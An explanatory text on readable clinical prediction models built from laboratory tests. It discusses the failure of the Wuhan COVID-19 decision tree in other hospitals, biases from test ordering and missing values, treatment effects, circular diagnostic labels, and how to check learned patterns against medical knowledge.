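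For death in hospital, a simple logistic regression on just urea nitrogen and albumin did slightly better than the formula, reaching 0.779. A more flexible readable model, an explainable boosting machine with the full laboratory panel and no pair terms, did clearly better, reaching 0.824. It also beat the formula on the two other outcomes where Meirman and colleagues compared them. So a model with one curve per marker recovers most of the accuracy lost in going from XGBoost to the formula.

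A product of powers can't represent a marker that is dangerous at both extremes, because the score can only rise or only fall as that marker increases. A short formula can also be hard to interpret. The liver formula divides by direct bilirubin, so a higher value lowers the score, although liver disease usually raises direct bilirubin. Direct bilirubin is part of total bilirubin, which the formula squares, so the two exponents have to be interpreted together.

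Missing tests limit the formula's use. In MIMIC-IV, only about a fifth of the admissions set aside to evaluate the formula had all the results needed for the main comparison. Of those patients, 6.5% died, compared with 2.4% of all admissions, probably because doctors order albumin and similar tests for sicker patients. A version that used only commonly ordered tests covered 92% of admissions and reached an AUROC of 0.786.

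Meirman and colleagues then applied the two hospital formulas, unchanged, to intensive-care records from more than 200 US hospitals. The AUROC was 0.698 for death and 0.708 for sepsis. When they ran the procedure in reverse, a mortality formula found in the intensive-care records scored 0.771 in MIMIC-IV, almost the same as the formula found in MIMIC-IV itself. The intensive-care patients may therefore be harder to rank, since they are all very ill.

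The predicted risks were also less accurate there. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread out by the right amount, was about 0.7 for both outcomes, so the high risks were too high and the low ones too low. Meirman and colleagues say a hospital would have to check and recalibrate the formula before using it.

### Rules translated from a neural network

Lotfian Delouee and colleagues instead start with a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. It turns each patient's record into a list of 16 to 128 numbers, called an embedding. Small decision trees then find cut-offs in these numbers that separate the groups of patients. Doctors can't use the resulting rules, such as "the third number is above 0.52".

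To translate a rule, the researchers rank the original measurements by their influence on the numbers in it. The ranking combines how much the numbers respond to small changes in a measurement and how much weight the network's attention mechanism gives it. The researchers then fit a shallow tree to the top-ranked measurements, which produces a rule in ordinary clinical units.

They tried this on six public datasets. None was a routine blood panel, and one concerned income. They scored each yes-or-no rule by the average of its sensitivity and specificity, which for such a rule equals the AUROC. On five of the six datasets, translated rules scored higher than rules found directly in the raw values. On data from a large telephone survey about diabetes, the translated rules scored 0.758 and the raw-value rules scored 0.532.

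Calling these rules translations is misleading, though. A faithful translation would flag nearly the same patients as the original rule and so get nearly the same score. In the diabetes survey, the embedding rules scored only 0.549, far below their translations. In a heart disease dataset, they scored 0.985 and their translations 0.717. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues describe the translated rules as independently trained decision trees. A doctor can read and test such a rule, but it doesn't explain the network. The gains may also be too optimistic, because the researchers ranked the measurements using patients from the test set.

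### Three questions about COVID-19

One readable blood-test model has been tested unusually thoroughly in other hospitals. For *A machine learning-based model for survival prediction in patients with severe COVID-19* (2020), Yan, Zhang and colleagues studied patients in early 2020 at Tongji Hospital in Wuhan, which took many of the city's most severe cases. They trained XGBoost on 375 patients, 46% of whom died, using more than 80 measurements.

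They ranked the measurements by how much the trees used them, then added them to a new model one at a time until its F1 score stopped improving. Lactate dehydrogenase alone gave an F1 of 94%. Adding the lymphocyte percentage (the share of white cells that are lymphocytes) raised it to 96%, and adding CRP raised it to 98%. A fourth measurement didn't improve it. Finally, they replaced the 150 trees with a single tree, trained on the 351 patients who had all three results.

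Trisotech's *COVID19 Mortality Risk Yan*, a software company's version of the tree, lists the risk of death at each end point:

| Lactate dehydrogenase (U/L) | CRP (mg/L) | Lymphocytes (%) | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 or more | any | any | 98% |
| below 365 | below 41.2 | any | 0% |
| below 365 | 41.2 or more | above 14.7 | 25% |
| below 365 | 41.2 or more | 14.7 or less | 85% |

The CRP threshold is 41 mg/L (4.1 mg/dL). For a patient with a CRP of 40 mg/L, a rise in lactate dehydrogenase from 364 to 365 changes the predicted risk from 0% to 98%. No laboratory measures lactate dehydrogenase precisely enough to justify such a jump. With an additive curve or a logistic regression, the risk would usually change much more gradually.

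Yan and colleagues gave a medical reason for each marker. Lactate dehydrogenase rises when tissue breaks down, including in severe lung disease. CRP reflects persistent inflammation, and low lymphocyte counts are common in severe COVID-19. The published version, *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*, describes the finding on lactate dehydrogenase as consistent with current medical knowledge. It covers 485 patients and reports that the model predicted death more than ten days in advance with over 90% accuracy.

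The team trained the tree on each patient's last blood sample, often taken when the patient was close to death or ready to go home. Telling those two groups apart is much easier than predicting at admission who will die. To measure how far ahead the tree could predict, the team also ran it on earlier samples. In the first version of the study, they measured how long before the outcome each patient's predictions became and stayed correct, which averaged about nine days. Doctors can't use this figure in the same way, because they can't identify that point until the outcome is known. Ferreira (2022), in *Time-to-event assessment for the discovery of the proper prognostic value*, objects to predicting only whether a patient lives or dies and prefers methods that model the time until death.

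### A thousand versions of the tree

The published version's test group had 110 patients, of whom only 13 died. Other researchers used the original data to see how far the results depended on chance. They trained 1,000 new trees, each on a random 70% of the 351 training patients, and ran every tree on the test patients.

The trees correctly predicted 86% of the deaths on average, but the figure ranged from 62% (8 of the 13 deaths) to 100%. On average, 70% of the patients a tree predicted would die did die, with a range from 52% to 81%. The results for survivors varied much less. Even for blood samples taken one day before the outcome, some trees missed a third of the deaths.

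All 1,000 trees used the same three markers and the same training method, so a doctor would probably have found any of them equally convincing. According to the reanalysis, 159 of the 351 training patients died (45%), compared with 12% of the test patients. A tree trained on patients of whom nearly half died will tend to predict death too often in hospitals where fewer patients die.

The tree failed in other hospitals mainly because survivors there had much higher lactate dehydrogenase than survivors in Wuhan. The difference in death rates alone would not have ruined it. If the branch with a 98% risk included the same share of dying patients and the same share of survivors in a hospital where 10% of patients die, the risk in that branch would still be about 87%.

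### The tree outside Wuhan

Quanjel and colleagues tried the tree on Dutch patients, and Dupuis and colleagues tried it on patients in French intensive care. *Improving and Externally Validating Mortality Prediction Models for COVID-19 Using Publicly Available Data* (Chatterjee, Wilmink and colleagues, 2022) reports another test of the tree, on data released by these two teams and the Wuhan team. The ranges in the table cover the middle half of each group.

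| Patients | Deaths | Lactate dehydrogenase, survivors | Lactate dehydrogenase, those who died | AUROC, tree | AUROC, age alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | 154 of 344 | 251 (201–312) | 558 (420–719) | 0.868 | 0.833 |
| Netherlands | 61 of 305 | 314 (247–433) | 443 (351–555) | 0.633 | 0.775 |
| France, intensive care | 42 of 116 | 389 (324–515) | 493 (418–623) | 0.552 | 0.645 |

In the Wuhan data, the threshold of 365 falls between the survivors and the patients who died. In the Netherlands, more than a quarter of the survivors were above it, and in French intensive care more than half were. These ranges imply that at most about 43% of the Dutch patients and 53% of the French patients in the "98%" branch died.

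In all three countries, lactate dehydrogenase was still higher in patients who died, which supports the medical reasoning about it. The other two markers, CRP and lymphocyte percentage, did not differ detectably between survivors and non-survivors in French intensive care, where almost everyone had severe inflammation. Even in the Wuhan data, the tree's advantage over age alone was small enough to be due to chance.

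Results were similar at a London hospital. Gupta, Marks and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults*, tested the tree on 411 patients, 115 of whom died. The tree's AUROC was 0.58, the lowest of the ten models for predicting death, while age alone reached 0.76. Only 183 patients had a lactate dehydrogenase result from admission, so the researchers estimated the missing values statistically. Results were similar when they used only patients with complete data. None of the 22 models was consistently more useful than the best single predictor, which was age for death and oxygen saturation for deterioration.

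Barish and colleagues published their own test of the model as *External validation demonstrates limited clinical utility of the interpretable mortality prediction model* (2021). The Wuhan team replied in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which had also published the original paper. The team had acknowledged from the outset that their data came from a single hospital and that other data might produce a different model.

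The tree appears to do better in *Severity and mortality prediction models to triage Indian COVID-19 patients*, where it predicted death or survival with 88% accuracy in 120 Indian patients, although it was only 65% accurate for severity. The 88% figure is hard to judge without knowing how many of the patients died. If 12% had died, a model that predicted survival for everyone would have been just as accurate.

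The London test used admission samples, whereas the Wuhan team had trained the tree on final ones. This is a fair objection to the test, but the Wuhan team had reported 90% accuracy on any blood sample and recommended the tree for deciding which patients to treat first, which hospitals often have to do at admission.

### Which three-variable model reached 0.89

Galanter, Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting clinical outcomes among hospitalized COVID-19 patients using both local and published models*, tested eight models developed in China on patients at a Chicago hospital. The best was a logistic regression on age, lactate dehydrogenase and CRP, with an AUROC of 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.82–0.96). It was also developed from Wuhan patients, but by a different team from the one behind the Wuhan tree. The tree's AUROC in Chicago was 0.69 (0.60–0.79).

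The two models share two of their three markers, lactate dehydrogenase and CRP, so the result supports those markers. It also supports readable models in general. Galanter and colleagues had trained a random forest with 11 inputs on their own earlier patients, and its score of 0.84 on the same test group was not detectably different from that of the imported three-variable model.

The better model differed from the tree in two ways, and the comparison can't separate their effects. First, it included age, and Galanter and colleagues note that the three models without age all performed poorly. The Wuhan team's method may not have selected age because blood values from patients' last days already separated those who died from those who survived almost perfectly. Second, the better model used weights instead of thresholds. If every patient's lactate dehydrogenase were 100 units higher in Chicago,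 a weighted sum would still rank them in the same order, but a tree would predict near-certain death for many more of them. The weighted sum's predicted risks would also be wrong, but AUROC doesn't measure that error.

In Chicago, about one patient in ten died, but more than a quarter had lactate dehydrogenase above 365. Galanter and colleagues say this contributed to the tree's poor performance. They don't know why the values were higher, but suggest that patients may have come to hospital later in the infection. Differences between laboratories could also contribute, as could rough handling of samples, which can burst blood cells and release the enzyme.

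Choosing better thresholds might not have been enough. *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality* describes a new model that combined the tree's three markers with age and sex. Its AUROC was 0.91 in the Italian patients used to train it, 0.88 on the earliest samples from a second group, and only 0.60 in a third group (confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75).

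The Wuhan tree used sensible markers, each pointing in the medically expected direction, and a doctor could read it in seconds. This did not show that 365 was the right cut-off for Chicago or London, or that patients above it had a 98% risk of dying. Readers could judge the markers from medical knowledge, but checking the numbers required data from other patients.

The tree's simplicity did make its failure easy to find and explain. Galanter and colleagues had identified 41 relevant papers but could run only eight of the models, often because the papers left out the coefficients or the models needed data that the hospital didn't have. The tree fits in a table of four rows, and comparing local lactate dehydrogenase values with the first threshold showed much of what had gone wrong. Any hospital considering such a tree can first count how many of its past survivors the tree would have predicted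 to die.

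## How test ordering, treatment and labelling shape what a model learns

The Wuhan tree used sensible markers, but its numbers depended on when and where doctors had taken the blood. All hospital data have this problem to some degree. A creatinine value reaches a training set only after a doctor orders the test, a nurse draws the blood and an analyser measures it. Treatment may already have changed the value or the patient's prospects, and someone has to decide which patients count as having the disease. Any of these steps can create a pattern that predicts the outcome. A contribution chart sometimes reveals such a pattern, but it can also hide it or make it look medically sound.

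### Test orders that predict better than test results

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) compared how well blood test results and doctors' decisions to order the tests predicted survival. They studied 272 common laboratory tests in 669,452 patients, nearly everyone seen at two large Boston hospitals over one year. They counted patients as survivors if hospital records showed them as alive three years later. For each patient and test, they randomly picked one result from that year, along with the previous result of the same test if there was one.

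The researchers first looked only at whether a patient had had each test, regardless of the result. After adjustment for age, sex and race, this alone predicted survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). For 211 of those tests, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, which included cholesterol and a prostate cancer marker, they were less likely to die. These hospitals typically ordered cholesterol tests at routine check-ups, which relatively healthy people attend, so the link with survival doesn't mean that the test protects patients.

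They then compared each test's result with its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's previous test of the same kind. The result, the timing or both improved the prediction for 174 tests. Timing did better than the result for 118 of these (68%), including creatinine, urea, CRP, lactate dehydrogenase, platelets, white cells and haematocrit. The result did better for albumin, haemoglobin and red cell distribution width. Haematocrit and haemoglobin carry nearly the same information, so the result and timing must have performed similarly for some tests.

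The white cell count shows how large the effect can be:

| White cell count | When doctors ordered it | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 am | 85.4% |
| Low | 4 pm | 93.0% |
| High | 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal | Less than a day after the previous count | 78.9% |
| Low | At least a year after the previous count | 97.4% |
| High | At least a year after the previous count | 95.3% |

Doctors rarely order a blood count at 4 am, or twice in a day, unless they think the patient is ill. Patients tested at night are more often inpatients, but this explained only part of the difference in survival. In October 2018, the journal corrected the graph of survival by hour in *Biases in electronic health record data*. The graph's axis should have run from 0.6 to 1.0 but was printed starting at 0, so the 85.4% survival rate would have looked like about 64%. The correction changes no other figure.

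The 68% comes from models that received two consecutive results, and the time between them was often the best predictor. With only one result, the value or its high or low flag was the best single predictor for 126 of 248 tests, and the hour or day was best for 118. Three-year survival is also a broad measure of how ill someone is, and the test value would surely matter more for a specific diagnosis such as anaemia.

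Other, smaller studies had found similar effects. According to Agniel and colleagues, Pivovarov analysed 70 tests in 14,000 patients and found that the interval between measurements adds information beyond the result itself. Hripcsak and Albers found that patients with kidney failure were more likely than healthier patients to have their creatinine measured between 10 pm and 6 am. Researchers use the term "informative missingness" for the information contained in whether, when and how often a test was ordered.

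Some markers also rise and fall over the day, and these biological rhythms are easy to confuse with patterns in when staff order tests. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a 24-hour pattern in the glucose levels of critically ill patients, which researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work showed that it arose at least partly because staff sampled sicker patients more often.

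### How ordering patterns get into the model

A classifier can learn from ordering patterns even if it isn't given test times, because its developers must decide how to handle the tests that each patient didn't have. That decision also affects what a chart can show.

Some boosted-tree software sends missing results down whichever branch worked better in training. The hypothetical sepsis classifier described earlier, which treated any lactate dehydrogenase result as a sign of higher risk, could have learned its rule this way. A doctor can spot the rule in the chart when a normal result raises the predicted risk. But when the result is 600, the bar combines the effect of the high value with the effect of the doctor's decision to order the test. The bar looks plausible, and the doctor can't tell how much of it comes from the order.

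Other developers fill in missing results with the average. If the average lactate dehydrogenase is 212.4, a tree can isolate the untested patients with two splits, at 212.3 and 212.5. A waterfall plot would then show "lactate dehydrogenase 212.4: lowers risk", which looks like it describes an unremarkable test result. A dependence plot of all patients would show a suspicious notch at exactly 212.4.

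A third option is to enter a code such as zero in place of a missing value. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, describe a dataset used to predict death from pneumonia in which 91% of patients had no recorded heart rate and were given a zero. No patient had a recorded rate between 38 and 125, which covers the whole normal range, so the zeros evidently stood for normal heart rates. Staff may also leave out laboratory results because they are normal.

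An additive curve model trained on these data gave its lowest risk, −0.04, to a heart rate of zero. The data included no patients with rates between 38 and 125, so the model connected the high risks on either side and added 0.22 to the score in that range. This does no harm as long as staff leave normal rates out. If the hospital starts recording them, a patient with a healthy rate of 80 will get a higher score than before. Chen, Tan and colleagues expect most other types of model to learn the same pattern, and report that earlier users of the dataset hadn't noticed the problem. They repaired the model by hand, lowering the curve in the normal range to about its level at zero.

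The curve showed the raised section because it covers heart rates that no training patient had. A SHAP summary plot of the training patients would not have shown it, because each dot in that plot represents a patient's actual heart rate.

The same paper uses the height of the curve at the "missing" code to test whether missing results carry information. The software centres each curve so that its average height over all patients is zero. If results are missing purely by chance, the untested patients are a random sample, so the curve's height at the "missing" code should also be close to zero. The test divides this height by its standard error, and a ratio beyond about ±2 is evidence that missing results carry information. The test gave such evidence for bilirubin in an intensive-care dataset.

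Chen, Tan and colleagues checked the test by deleting patients' ages from real data. When they deleted 30% at random, the test raised a false alarm in 0.5% of the datasets, compared with 5.5% for a standard method. When the deletions depended on the patients' other values, the test detected the dependence in 89% of the datasets, compared with 100% for the standard method. A positive result means that missing values predict the outcome, but it doesn't show why the values are missing.

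Developers can also drop patients with incomplete results, which makes the remaining group sicker. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Those whose illness was a constant threat to life had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients, so requiring plenty of results excludes healthy patients more often. A chart of each marker's contribution cannot show this, because it has no bar for excluded patients and excluding them also shifts the baseline.

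Some models use the number of tests as an input, and that number depends on more than how ill the patient is. Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias in Critical Care Data*, studied 23,426 intensive-care patients in Boston. After adjustment for severity and other characteristics, older patients had fewer laboratory tests in their first 24 hours, although staff checked their vital signs more often. The frequency of measurement also helped to predict death. If a model treats frequent testing as a sign of danger, it may underestimate the risk of an older patient whose doctors ordered fewer tests. A chart of what drove the prediction would show that the number of tests lowered the score, but not that age had affected that number.

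### When testing practice changes

Ordering patterns contain useful information as well as noise. Agniel and colleagues point out that a test ordered at 4 am reflects the doctor's experience, intuition and examination of the patient, most of which is recorded nowhere else. Using this information isn't an error, and it may make a model more accurate in the hospital where it was trained.

A model that relies on whether a test was ordered can become inaccurate when the reasons for ordering change. Suppose doctors order lactate dehydrogenase for 10% of patients. Of those tested, 20% have sepsis, compared with 3.3% of the untested, so the overall rate is 5%. A model that looks only at whether the test was done will correctly predict 20% for the tested patients and 3.3% for the rest. If the hospital then adds the test to its standard admission panel, the model will predict 20% for everyone, four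 times the true average, although the patients are no sicker.

The contribution chart describes the model as accurately after the panel change as before it, so checking whether the explanation is faithful won't reveal the failure. A doctor might notice that every patient's chart now has the same red bar, but someone who knows that the panel changed could find the cause much sooner.

Relying on test ordering can also make a model less useful, even while clinical practice stays the same. If a sepsis alarm depends heavily on a worried doctor having ordered blood tests at night, it adds little to what that doctor already suspected. It could still help a colleague who takes over the patient in the morning.

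When researchers combine data from several hospitals, a missing result can have a purely technical cause. In *Informative missingness*, Tan, Getzen and colleagues (2023) studied laboratory data from 69,939 COVID-19 patients at 15 sites in three countries. The patterns of missing results revealed mapping problems at seven sites. Mapping links each hospital's own name for a test to a shared name, and if the link fails, the hospital may appear never to have ordered the test. A model trained on such data may learn to associate a missing CRP with a particular hospital, and so with that hospital's death rate.

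Tan and colleagues also found clinical information in missing results. Tests fell into groups that reflected how doctors order them, and changes in missing results over time might help to identify severe cases. A chart that shows "CRP missing" as a contribution doesn't show whether a doctor saw no need for the test or a database connection failed.

### When treatment makes a dangerous value look safe

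Treatment can reverse the relationship between a marker and the outcome. Suppose that the risk of death rises steadily with creatinine in untreated patients, and that treatment brings the risk to 15% at any creatinine level. The table shows what the hospital's records would contain if doctors treated every patient with creatinine of 3.5 mg/dL or above, and what they would contain if doctors treated a larger share of patients at higher creatinine levels.

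| Creatinine (mg/dL) | Risk without treatment | Recorded risk, strict cut-off | Share treated, gradual approach | Recorded risk, gradual approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| 4 | 30% | 15% | 60% | 21% |
| 5 | 40% | 15% | 100% | 15% |

With the strict cut-off, the recorded risk climbs to almost 25% just below 3.5, then drops suddenly to 15%. With the gradual approach, the risk doesn't drop suddenly, but it still peaks in the middle of the range and is lower for patients with the worst kidney function. Any accurate model will learn these patterns.

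Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, searched real data for sudden jumps in risk near round numbers and for paradoxical falls in risk as a marker gets worse. They trained additive curve models to predict death. To find jumps, they tested whether each step in a curve fitted the outcomes better than a straight line across it. To find paradoxical falls, they looked for points where a curve stopped rising and began to fall. They ignored valleys because it is normal for a marker to have a healthy range with higher risk on both sides.

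Their first dataset covered pneumonia patients at 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988. The risk of death rose quickly as urea nitrogen increased from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then stayed flat up to 80, although it would probably have kept rising without treatment. Creatinine above 5 mg/dL was associated with better survival, even after adjustment for the other recorded risk factors. A history of asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death, and chronic lung disease with 18% lower odds.

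*Intelligible Models for Healthcare*, a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues, popularized the example of a model that linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Patients with asthma died less often than other patients because doctors knew they were vulnerable and often sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

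Lengerich and colleagues then compared three successive versions of a dataset from one Boston hospital's intensive-care units, which together span about three decades. Some of the patterns faded, but others did not:

| Input | Pattern in older records | Pattern in newer records |
|---|---|---|
| Urea nitrogen | Risk rises sharply from 20 to 35 mg/dL, then stays flat to 100 | Much smaller rise |
| Age | Risk jumps at 50, 55, 60 and 80 | Jumps at 50, 55 and 60 smoothed out, jump at 80 remains |
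| Sodium | Risk falls above 150 mEq/L | Risk still falls above 150 |
| Creatinine | Weaker paradoxical fall | Highest risk at 3 to 5 mg/dL, sharp fall above that |

They attribute the improvement in the urea curve to better treatment and to doctors using urea as one of several signs instead of on its own. They think the creatinine paradox grew stronger because treatment of severe kidney failure became more effective, and they suggest that patients with moderately high creatinine might benefit from some of the same care.

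Treatment records in the newest version give this account some support. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes to patients with sodium above 150, and their use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at a creatinine of 3 and again at 6. The rise at 6 fits the falling risk better than the rise at 3, where the most dangerous range begins.

The creatinine curve could have other causes. Frail patients have little muscle to produce creatinine and rarely reach very high values, and people on long-term dialysis can live for years with values that would be an emergency in someone else. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that only prospective studies could establish the cause, and that small numbers of patients at the extremes can produce false jumps in the curve.

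A single patient's chart reveals a treatment effect only if the patient's value falls where the pattern looks wrong. A doctor would be surprised by a blue bar next to a creatinine of 8, but not by a long red bar next to a creatinine of 4, although the same distorted curve produced both. The flat section of the urea curve is even harder to spot, because patients at 45 and 90 would get almost the same red bar and doctors wouldn't see the two charts side by side. A dependence plot or an additive model's curve shows the whole pattern.

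The prediction may still be correct. A patient with a sodium of 158 has a lower risk of death than one might expect, as long as doctors keep treating such patients as intensively as before. Using the score to decide who needs treatment is dangerous.

### Labels built from the same blood tests

Label circularity produces a chart that looks medically sound, because the diagnosis the model learned to predict was based on the markers in the chart. The problem is therefore harder to notice than the patterns described so far, which can look strange.

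The anaemia models described earlier are the simplest case. Removing haemoglobin from their inputs would barely help, because haematocrit in percent is normally about three times haemoglobin in g/dL. A haematocrit below 36% therefore identifies nearly the same patients as a haemoglobin below 12 g/dL.

In kidney disease the circularity is less obvious, because a formula stands between the marker and the label. Doctors usually diagnose chronic kidney disease when the estimated filtration rate stays below 60 for at least three months, or when there are other signs of kidney damage. Laboratories calculate this rate from creatinine, age and sex. For a man with a creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL, a widely used formula from 2021 is:

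filtration rate = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age

A 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL has an estimated filtration rate of 69, and one with a creatinine of 1.5 has a rate of 53. The estimate falls below 60 at a creatinine of about 1.35 for a 60-year-old man and about 1.22 for an 80-year-old man. The formula uses different constants for women, and for a 60-year-old woman the estimate falls below 60 at about 1.06.

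A boosted-tree model trained on these labels will learn that high creatinine raises the risk, and that the same creatinine level means a higher risk in an older patient or a woman. A dependence plot coloured by age or sex would show both effects. The model has only recovered the formula behind the labels, which reflects its designers' knowledge that women and older people tend to have less muscle and so make less creatinine. A kidney specialist could easily mistake the plot for evidence that the model had learned this physiology itself.

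Sepsis labels are partly circular. Under the international definition of 2016, a patient has sepsis if an infection has caused a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which grades six organ systems from 0 to 4. In the original version of the score, three of the six grades come from ordinary blood tests:

| Points | Platelets (thousand per microlitre) | Bilirubin (mg/dL) | Creatinine (mg/dL) |
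|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 or more | below 1.2 | below 1.2 |
| 1 | 100–149 | 1.2–1.9 | 1.2–1.9 |
| 2 | 50–99 | 2.0–5.9 | 2.0–3.4 |
| 3 | 20–49 | 6.0–11.9 | 3.5–4.9 |
| 4 | below 20 | 12.0 or more | 5.0 or more |

If an infection raises a patient's creatinine from 1.0 to 2.1 mg/dL, the patient gains two SOFA points and meets the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis. A model given the 2.1 value will predict sepsis, and the chart will attribute much of that prediction to creatinine. Platelets and bilirubin will also rank high, with low platelets and high bilirubin raising the risk. These directions match the textbook because medical experts wrote them into the label. A ranking led by these three markers therefore can't count as evidence that the model's pattern is medically sound until the reader knows how the study defined sepsis.

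Steps in a model's creatinine curve at 1.2, 2.0 and 3.5 mg/dL, where the SOFA points change, may be a sign that the model has learned the definition of sepsis. Treatment thresholds can also produce steps in these places, because doctors use the same scores. Lengerich and colleagues found a peak near 3.5 mg/dL in models that predicted death, an outcome that isn't defined by SOFA, so the definition of sepsis can't explain that peak.

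The problem is smaller when the blood sample is taken well before the diagnosis. A creatinine of 1.9 at noon can help predict that the patient will meet the definition by evening, which a doctor may find useful. But the model may mainly be predicting that creatinine will pass 2.0, which is a narrower task than detecting an infection that is getting out of control.

Labels from diagnosis codes, like those for the Leipzig sepsis classifier, depend on the doctor's judgement rather than a fixed formula. A doctor who sees a high CRP is more likely to diagnose sepsis, so a model trained on the codes partly learns what persuades doctors. Agniel and colleagues note that a diabetes code gives the date of diagnosis, not the start of the disease, and that reimbursement rules can influence which code a doctor enters. They cite a study in which payments for depression screening greatly increased the number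 of new depression-related diagnoses.

A contribution chart can't reveal label circularity on its own, because it doesn't show where the labels came from. Developers can remove the tests that define the label, as Meirman and colleagues did for their formulas, but related markers may still carry much of the same information. For example, a model without creatinine can still use urea.

### Contamination, analysers and hospitals

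Some patterns arise between ordering the test and seeing the result. If a nurse draws blood close to an intravenous drip, the fluid can dilute the sample. According to HCPLive's *Can AI Fix This Hidden Hospital Error?* (2026), this affects about 2% of complete blood counts.

When a fifth of the sample is drip fluid, a haemoglobin of 12.5 g/dL becomes 10.0, a white cell count of 10 thousand becomes 8 thousand, and a platelet count of 200 thousand becomes 160 thousand. An anaemia classifier will raise the patient's predicted risk, and the chart will correctly attribute this to the haemoglobin of 10.0. The explanation is faithful and plausible, but the patient isn't anaemic. Comparing the results with the last sample could expose the error, because all three values fell by the same fraction, but a chart of today's values doesn't show that. Only patients with a drip can have this contamination,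 so it isn't spread evenly across patients.

Other models can screen for contaminated samples. HCPLive reports AUROCs of 0.972 and 0.957 for two such models, which aren't yet ready for routine use. Because contamination is rare, even a detector this good can raise several false alarms for every contaminated sample it finds.

The choice of analyser can also depend on how ill the patient is. *LabWAS*, a genetic study of laboratory results, excluded tests from bedside devices where other tests measured the same substance, because the devices are more prone to technical artefacts and hospitals tend to use them in intensive and emergency care. If sicker patients more often have their haemoglobin measured on an emergency-department analyser that reads slightly high, a model may learn that slightly higher haemoglobin means higher risk. The chart would show only a haemoglobin bar, with no sign of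 the analyser, and a doctor could wrongly attribute the pattern to dehydration, which concentrates the blood.

Mismatched units cause cruder errors. *lab*, which describes software for preparing laboratory records, notes that hospitals may record CRP in mg/dL or mg/L, and that the same test may have different codes. If a model expects mg/dL, a healthy 8 mg/L left unconverted is treated as an alarming 8 mg/dL, ten times the true value. The chart would show "CRP 8: raises risk", which looks reasonable. An unconverted 400 mg/L would be easier to catch, because a CRP of 400 mg/dL is far above any value a doctor would have seen.

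Hospitals also see different patients. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* explains that first-line care often tests people to rule out serious disease, so its data contain many normal values from a small set of tests. Specialists at academic hospitals look for rarer diseases after standard tests have been inconclusive, so their data contain more abnormal values from a wider range of tests. A low sodium result may be an isolated finding in first-line care but one of many abnormalities at an academic hospital, and a model trained in one setting can give it the wrong weight in the other.

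*International electronic health record-derived COVID-19 clinical course profiles* covers 27,584 COVID-19 cases at 96 hospitals in five countries, and found that laboratory results at diagnosis varied as much between hospitals as between countries. In a larger study of 342 hospitals by the same international consortium, *International Comparisons of Harmonized Laboratory Value Trajectories to Predict Severe COVID-19*, differences between individual sites were greater than those between countries.

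The larger study also found that markers mostly moved in the same direction in severe disease across sites, and that each test predicted severity about equally well in North America and Europe. This is good evidence that the link between these markers and severe COVID-19 is physiological, because a quirk of one hospital's testing would be unlikely to recur at so many others. The evidence is stronger for the direction of a marker's effect than for any particular cut-off.

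Training on data from several hospitals doesn't remove site effects and can add new ones. Suppose 15% of patients at a referral hospital have sepsis, compared with 3% at a district hospital, and the referral hospital's analyser reports slightly larger platelets. In the combined data, larger platelet readings would predict sepsis even if platelet size had nothing to do with the disease, because they indicate which hospital the patient was in. A chart explaining the model's predictions would show platelet size as a driver of risk, and its author could find published links between platelet size and sepsis to support it. Testing the model on held-back patients from the same two hospitals would not reveal the error, but calculating the effect of platelet size within each hospital would.

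## Checking a learned pattern against medical knowledge

Since researchers can find published support for almost any chart afterwards, a better test of whether a pattern is medically sound is one that the pattern could fail. Six steps make up such a test, and each can exclude a different kind of error:

| Step | What it can exclude |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the expected direction and shape for each marker before seeing the model | Reasons invented to fit the result |
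| 2. Compare the learned curves with these expectations | Swapped labels, wrong units and other gross errors |
| 3. Retrain the model on resampled patients | Patterns that depend on a few patients |
| 4. Repeat the work at another hospital | Quirks of the first hospital |
| 5. Remove or shuffle the suspected artefact | Reliance on that artefact |
| 6. Look for biological evidence that doesn't come from the model | Patterns that predict well but have no basis in the disease |

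Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict bloodstream infection within two days, and low albumin raises the predicted risk. The liver makes albumin, and its level falls during inflammation, so a low value could be an early sign of infection. Albumin is also low in many people with chronic illness, who catch infections more easily. The pattern could also be an artefact of where patients are treated. Staff on one high-dependency ward measure albumin in every patient each morning, while other wards measure it only on request. Patients on that ward have catheters that let bacteria in, and fluid from their drips dilutes their albumin, so the model may be using low albumin as a marker of being on that ward.

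All three explanations predict more infections in patients with low albumin, so a team that wrote down only "low albumin, higher risk" would learn almost nothing from being right. The written expectations have to cover points on which the explanations differ:

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Inflammation | Albumin has fallen in the past few days, and its effect shrinks when the model also receives CRP |
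| Chronic illness | Albumin was already low months ago, and the old value predicts infection almost as well as today's |
| Ward routine | Patients with a normal result have a higher risk than untested patients, and low albumin adds no risk within a ward |

The team should also draw the curve it expects. For example, risk might fall steadily as albumin rises to 3.5 g/dL and stay level above that. A notch at exactly 4.0 g/dL, the value the software enters for untested patients, would then count as a mismatch even if the overall direction is right.

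### Expectations from doctors who haven't seen the model

Learned patterns are rarely checked against medical knowledge. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reports that the 16 kidney-disease studies that included explanations gave mostly technical ones, without clinical validation.

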